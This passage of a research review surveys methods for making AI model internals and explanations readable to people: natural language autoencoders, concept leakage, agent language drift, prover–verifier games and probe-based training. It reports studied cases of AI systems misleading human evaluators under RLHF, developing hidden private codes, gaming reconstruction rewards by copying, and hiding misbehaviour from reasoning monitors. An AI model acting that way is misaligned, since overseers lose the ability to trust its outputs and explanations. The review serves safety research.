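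Descriptions with the same reconstruction score can differ in how well they are written. In informal experiments, the researchers removed a logarithm from the reward. Training slowed, but at any given score the descriptions were much better written and more coherent.

A readable description can also become less useful. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 autoencoder runs through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Every evaluation improved quickly in the first 100 rounds. After that, two got worse while reconstruction kept improving. One was the test of whether descriptions reveal the period of an old book. In the other, Qwen3-8B had to answer a maths problem immediately, and the description had to mention a plausible method for solving it.

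Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these facts may contribute little to reconstruction, so longer training replaces them with details that contribute more. This would explain the decline, but they did not test it directly. However, descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word and an artificially injected concept for most of the training, so the best time to stop depends on what an auditor wants to know.

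Descriptions can improve reconstruction by copying the input without explaining anything. A variant that read activations from 12 consecutive positions produced descriptions that repeated, on average, 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, explained 64% of the variance. The variant explained about 80%, so copying could account for much of its score. Its results on the other evaluations were mostly no worse, but a person who already has the text learns nothing from a copy of it.

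Training can also reward a model for avoiding errors by making less specific claims. Bazzani and Mossing got vague descriptions when they penalised false claims throughout training. One description of some indie music tags began "Music listing involving release or artist context", which contains fewer errors than a description that names the wrong genre but tells the reader very little.

### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

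Concept bottleneck models are supposed to make decisions that people can follow. They first score a list of named concepts, such as "striped" or "has hooves", then predict a label from those scores. Training usually rewards accuracy on both the concepts and the label.

A model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose half of the pictures show zebras, half show tigers, and the only concept is "striped". Every animal is striped, so the true concept contains no information about which animal it is. But the model could score every zebra 0.91 and every tiger 0.99. A person would read both scores as "striped", while the label predictor could use the difference to separate the animals perfectly. Concept accuracy and label accuracy would both be 100%, but the concept would explain none of the decisions.

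Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

with C the true concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the label. In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. A score can also leak information about other concepts. In an illustration from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to label people as male or female uses its score for "young" to encode the name of a basketball team.

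Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so the usual scores can miss it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that have similar concept and label scores but different amounts of leakage. The leaked information can help someone who only wants correct labels, especially when the list of concepts is too short, but it is a problem for someone who reads the list to find out why the model chose a label.

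Direct measures of leakage also have gaps. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two such measures. One design, ECBM, scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the picture instead of from its concepts. Leakage estimates also depend on the classifier used to compute them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that this choice affected how stable its estimates were, even on synthetic data.

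### Agents that drift away from English

Experiments with communicating agents show what happens when a model already trained on English is rewarded for how well another model can use its output. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected a model that translated French into English to one that translated that English into German. They then trained the pair to produce good German, with no reward for good English.

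On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation, the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. Most of the German gain did not require the English to drift. When only the second model was trained and the first kept its original English, the German still reached 22.4. Training the first model as well raised the German by about two more points and lowered the English by almost 15.

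Adding a reward for likely English raised the English score to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the text used to train the language model that gave the reward. But this reward depended only on the English sentence, not on the French one. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message meant to say "2 elephants and 1 lion". The sentence "democracy is a political system" would still get a high score from the language model, and a second agent could learn that it means "2 elephants and 1 lion".

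BLEU is an indirect measure of what people understand. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested people directly. A speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener had to pick the right one. The table compares the accuracy of the machine listener that trained with each speaker to that of human listeners, who gave 400 answers per speaker. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

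| Speaker | Machine listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Image captioner, no reward for communicating | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner trained on the listener's success | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a language penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Speaker trained only on the listener's success | 98% | 50% |

The speaker that scored best among machines was useless to people. The penalty for straying from the captioner's original wording recovered less than half of the performance people had lost. The reward does not always do harm. When it was used only to choose among captions from a fixed model, people did better than with the plain captioner.

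In a further experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, which ruled out bad English and false statements. As more parts of the speaker and listener trained together, the machine listener's accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%. Chance could explain much of the small fall for people, but the change in the gap between the two listeners is harder to attribute to chance.

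In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so people had to guess which one it meant. The machine listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or darker pixels. The message would still pass a check for grammar or truth. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that translating agents' private protocols back into ordinary language is still unreliable.

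### Training on human approval

Whether replacing the machine reader with people solves the problem depends on what they are asked to do. People would not be impressed by a private code, but if the reward is their approval, training can still make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a stand-in for human judgement. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

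| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, model of human verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' answers hardly became more correct. On the stories, the trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try. Judged by approval rate alone, the models would have seemed to improve. Wen and colleagues caught the problem because they also compared people's verdicts with the right answers, as a decodability test does.

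A later attempt to replicate part of the study casts doubt on how often this happens. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, ICLR Blogposts, 2026) reports, from an inspection of the code, that the language model was given such a short piece of each story that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

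They fixed these problems for the general preference model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they made the missing text unavailable again but kept their other changes, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The replication suggests that the original effect was inflated, but it does not show that people would no longer be misled, because they did not repeat the human study or retrain the models in the other two set-ups.

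The original authors said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check everything. That is debatable for ordinary question answering, since a developer can supply the story. But people who rate descriptions of activations normally do lack this information. Someone rating the claim "the model suspects a test" can't look up the answer, much as the reward model couldn't read the story. Training a verbaliser on such ratings would therefore resemble the flawed version of the experiment more than the repaired one.

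Dingeto cites research that found a related effect. When developers train a model against a monitor of its written reasoning, the model can learn to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it.

### What a warm start and a language penalty guarantee

Defenders of natural language autoencoders can reply that the collapse has not happened. With the warm start and the language penalty, descriptions have stayed readable, and paraphrase tests found little sign of hidden meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough training would probably produce a hidden code, but they have not seen one in their runs.

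This penalty suits the task better than the one that allowed "democracy is a political system". It compares the verbaliser with an earlier version of itself on the same activation, so it penalises fluent but unrelated sentences. In the first four-word example, where all 24 codes receive the same reward, even a weak penalty of this kind would favour the ordinary code if the verbaliser had learned that code during the warm start.

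When a private code brings more reward, whether the penalty prevents it depends on the penalty's weight, β. In the example with recipes and restaurant reviews, suppose that after the warm start the verbaliser describes a review as "cooking" 70% of the time and as "sport" 10% of the time. Before weighting, the penalty for always using one word is −log₂ of its earlier probability, which is 0.51 bits for "cooking" and 3.32 bits for "sport". Reviews are a quarter of the cases, so a code that calls them "sport" instead of "cooking" raises the average penalty by 0.70β bits. The code also raises the reward by 0.5 bits, so the penalty prevents it only if β is above about 0.7. A larger β also makes it harder for the verbaliser to learn anything that the warm start did not teach it.

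Staying close to the warm start also preserves any flaws in it. Claude wrote the original summaries without seeing the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A verbaliser that never drifts from those summaries could keep producing similar plausible guesses.

Training first on true descriptions isn't enough by itself to prevent private codes either. Dingeto's sandbox autoencoders began this way, and the standard ones still developed such codes.

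The reported runs also cover a limited amount of training. Reconstruction improves roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. That may discourage long runs, but the reinforcement learning for one 27-billion-parameter model took only a day and a half on 16 GPUs, so a developer who wanted a higher score could continue for much longer. None of these autoencoder studies compared how well people understood the descriptions before and after reinforcement learning, the comparison that revealed the drift in Lazaridou and colleagues' captions.

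## Can a model be trained so that people can decode its state?

Developers can train a model for readability by putting people in the training loop, training the model to convince a weaker checker, rewarding explanations that let a reader predict its behaviour, or training its activations so that a probe can read chosen facts from them. Only the last approach acts directly on the internal state. For all four approaches, success with the readers used in training is weak evidence of readability until readers who took no part in training also do well.

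### Choosing models by how quickly people can use them

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) searched for models that are both accurate and easy for people to simulate. Their experiments with people used decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions about its features. Participants saw a tree and one case, and worked out what the tree would predict. The score was the average time participants took, and a shorter time counted as more interpretable.

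Testing hundreds of trees on people would cost too much, so the method limits the number of user studies:

1. A program trains 500 trees and considers only those above a set accuracy. This was 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and 80% for predicting from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000.
2. People try one tree. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, then estimates the response time for every untested tree. It assumes that trees relying on similar features take similar times.
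3. People next try the tree with the lowest value of μ − κσ, where μ is the predicted time, σ is the uncertainty and κ is a constant, here 1. The program then updates its estimates and repeats this step.

Suppose one tree has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from the time gives values of 18 and 16, so people try the second tree, which could be much faster. Each search had ten rounds of eight questions.

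Seven machine-learning researchers took the census quizzes and nine took the mushroom quizzes. Response times fell as the search went on, though the differences were not statistically significant. Practice probably explains little of the fall, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

On the mushroom data, the search settled on trees with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths from the first question to the answer. On the census data, it settled on trees with the fewest features. Lage and colleagues suggest that different notions of interpretability matter for different data, but they did not test why. One possible reason is that the data affect which property saves participants more time. Participants saw a list of the features that the tree used. Fewer features make this list quicker to search, while shorter paths leave fewer questions to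 answer. With one search per dataset and so few people, chance could also explain the difference.

The people whose response times guided the search also took the final quizzes, so no new readers tested the chosen trees. A search like this tends to select trees whose measured times were low by chance. If ten trees are equally fast and each measured average has a random error of 2 seconds, the one with the lowest average will look about 3 seconds faster than it is. Response time also doesn't account for mistakes, although participants' accuracy stayed above 85%.

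The researchers had hoped to use a new group from Amazon Mechanical Turk for each tree. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one tree and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds on another, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. A full search with groups of this size would have cost about $1,000 and still would not have reliably distinguished such similar trees.

### Convincing a weaker checker

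Prover–verifier training replaces the people in the loop with a small language model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied it to school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Each round has two stages:

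1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to get high scores from the verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role its solutions should be correct, and in the "sneaky" role they should be incorrect.

The sneaky solutions help train the next verifier to detect convincing errors. In the most successful version, the program compares each solution's score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that doesn't beat the average gets a reward of −1. If a solution beats the average, the size of its reward is the difference between the two scores. The reward is positive if the answer suits the solution's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and negative otherwise. For example, if three helpful solutions score 4, 2 and 0, the average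 is 2. The first gets +2 if its answer is correct and −2 if it is wrong, and the other two get −1 either way.

The comparison was a prover trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People took longer to judge them and made more mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues then tested people who had taken no part in training. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was correct, with 45 seconds for each. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later rounds. By the end, they did about as well as on solutions from the original model, which had learned from human-written maths, although the prover now solved many more problems.

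The prover trained for legibility was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively.

This is good evidence that training against a machine reader can help people, at least on school maths under time pressure. The paper also reports that people found sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but this comes from a pilot in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

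The method also depends on the verifier's size. Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that other settings would have fixed both problems.

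Checking a solution is also different from decoding a state. A contractor who finds an arithmetic error learns that the solution is wrong, but not what the model's activations encoded or whether the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by training two separate models. They trained the first, the solver, only to give correct answers and then kept it fixed. They trained the second, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a solution that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary way. Part of this gap may arise because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution.

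The translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, which the paper calls faithfulness. But two solutions can reach the same answer by completely different steps, so a clear translation may reveal little about how the solver worked. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did no experiments with people.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

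Simulatability can also serve as the training reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. A second language model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning and predicted how it would answer without the cue. When the simulator was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, and training used rewrites that led to a correct prediction.

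In one example, the model said eating a husband's last doughnut was acceptable, but only because the user had suggested that answer. Its original reasoning did not mention the user's influence. After training, it wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

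The improvement extended to new cues that favoured an answer, but hardly to cues that counted against one. On ordinary changes to a question, simulators' accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of four datasets it rose because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasoning became more informative. Training usually lowered accuracy on the task itself by one or two points. All the simulators were language models, so the results don't directly show whether people would benefit, though a plain admission of influence should be easy for them to understand.

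*Self-CTRL* rewards a model for stating rules that match its own behaviour. Copies of the model act as a jury and score whether a response follows the stated rule. In early attempts, the model often ended up stating the same rule, "be safe", in every situation. This rule fit whatever the model did but was useless for predicting when it would refuse a request. The researchers then asked for more specific rules and gave the jury members conflicting ethical views, so that the jurors would disagree about whether a response followed a vague rule.

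They tested the result with Gemini, a model from another developer, Google. Gemini read the rules and wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rules were true. The model refused 36% of these requests before its explanations were trained and 92% afterwards. The rules also helped Gemini predict the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, closing 81% of the gap between its accuracy without them and a perfect score. Before training, the rules had made its predictions slightly worse. This is stronger evidence than the jury's own score, but the reader was still a model rather than a person.

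Whether training helps can depend on which model reads the explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their unusual behaviour and mistakes, then tested the explanations on five simulators ranging from Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped none of the simulators before training. After training, they helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

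### Keeping chosen content readable

Dingeto applied training to the activations themselves, because changes to the verbaliser had not produced more trustworthy descriptions. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers called heads to one layer of a language model during training. The heads have to predict facts that the developer has designated, and their errors add to the model's usual loss:

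total loss = L_LM + w · L_heads

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, L_heads is the heads' loss, and w sets how much L_heads counts toward the total loss. Training adjusts the weights of both the model and the heads, so the model learns to store the designated facts in a form that a linear reader can use.

In the main test, Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M. The heads had to predict which words from a list had occurred in the preceding stretch of text and which listed word, if any, stood eight tokens back. After training, Dingeto fitted new probes to the activations and measured their AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The harm to language modeling is measured by the rise in L_LM on new text, in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

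| Words on the list | Head loss | w | Cost (nats) | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Naive | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Naive | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

An increase in loss of 0.010 nats raises perplexity by about 1%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in loss runs from −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero. With 512 words, perplexity rises by 15% to 22%.

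The naive version failed with 512 words. New probes could read nothing extra from the activations, which the heads' low loss did not reveal. Most of the words were rare, so the heads could reach a low loss by always predicting "absent". The balanced version prevents this by giving more weight to passages that contain the word.

Training that made the activations readable to a probe made them only partly readable in English. Dingeto trained a new verbaliser on the activations, and 44% to 46% of the words it named had occurred in the text, compared with at most 6% for the control model. A probe that found the same share of the words as the verbaliser was right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for true statements brought the verbaliser up to the probe's accuracy. In the synthetic sandbox, however, nearly all statements about designated content were true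 and the private codes disappeared.

A probe can still check what the verbaliser writes. On Pythia-160M, a new probe ranked true claims about designated words above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the control. When a program replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score, the probe's AUC was still 0.95, and the control probe's fell to chance.

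Dingeto did not test any people, and they would have learned little from these facts, since anyone with the text can see which words it contains. To be useful to an auditor, the heads would have to predict something the text does not show, such as whether the model represents its input as a test. Training them to do that requires correct labels, and nobody has reliable ones. Content that can be read from the activations may also have no effect on the model's decisions, and in this experiment intervening on the activations hardly changed the model's behaviour.

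The benefit disappears if later training leaves out the heads. A new probe's accuracy at identifying the word eight tokens back fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps, and to 17% by 2,000 steps. Applying the heads at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. A developer would therefore have to keep using the heads throughout later training.

### Testing the result on new readers

| Method | Reader used in training | New people tested afterwards | Main cost |
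|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | 7 or 9 researchers | No | A user study for each tree tried |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Small language model | Yes, 75 | About 20 points of accuracy |
| Kim and Lee | Small language model | No | Training and running a second model |
| Hase and Potts | Language-model simulator | No | Usually 1–2 points of accuracy |
| *Self-CTRL* | Jury of language models | No | Extra rewards to prevent vague rules |
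| RECAP | Linear heads | No | 0.010 nats for 64 words |

Only one of the six tested new people, and those people judged written solutions instead of decoding a model's state. The successes and failures of these methods still suggest how to evaluate a model trained for readability.

Some readers should take no part in training. In Dingeto's sandbox, replacing the reconstructor with an independent one lowered the reconstruction score by 0.17 to 0.38 after standard training, but by only about 0.003 with RECAP. The original reconstructor's score alone would not have shown this difference. A new linear probe takes little compute to fit, while a new reconstructor needs its own training run. Probes also need refitting as the model changes, because those fitted earlier in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. But a separate machine reader is only partly independent, since two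 language models trained on similar text can share habits that people lack.

Using several readers of different ability makes a misleading result easier to spot. *Would this change your answer?* would have reported that training worked if it had used only a weak simulator, and that training did harm if it had used only a strong one. Studies should report each reader's uplift separately. Each extra reader requires more testing, and the simulators' results do not show which of them most resembles a person.

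Human tests are needed during training as well as at the end, because readability can rise and then fall. In the autoencoder runs that Bazzani and Mossing followed, two evaluations got worse after the first 100 of 500 rounds while the reward kept improving. About 290 human answers at each of two checkpoints give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%. At 45 seconds per answer, that takes less than four hours per checkpoint. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 answers per checkpoint. These figures assume independent answers, so a study needs more answers if each person answers many questions.

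Each checkpoint needs new participants, or their gains from practice may be mistaken for an improvement in the model. If developers use the results to decide when to stop training, the final test needs another new group, because a checkpoint chosen for its high score probably scored well partly by chance.

An evaluation should also cover content that nobody designated for training. RECAP's probes were no better than the control's at checking claims about the next 64 most common words (AUC 0.66 vs. 0.70). Making some facts readable could also make others harder to read. In the sandbox, designating some slots lowered the readability of the rest from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15, although this did not happen on Pythia-160M.

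To run this check, people outside the training team could choose a list of facts and keep it secret until training ends. They would have to label each fact, which takes a lot of work when the text does not state it. The list would also be limited to facts that somebody had thought of, so a good result would not rule out important unreadable content.
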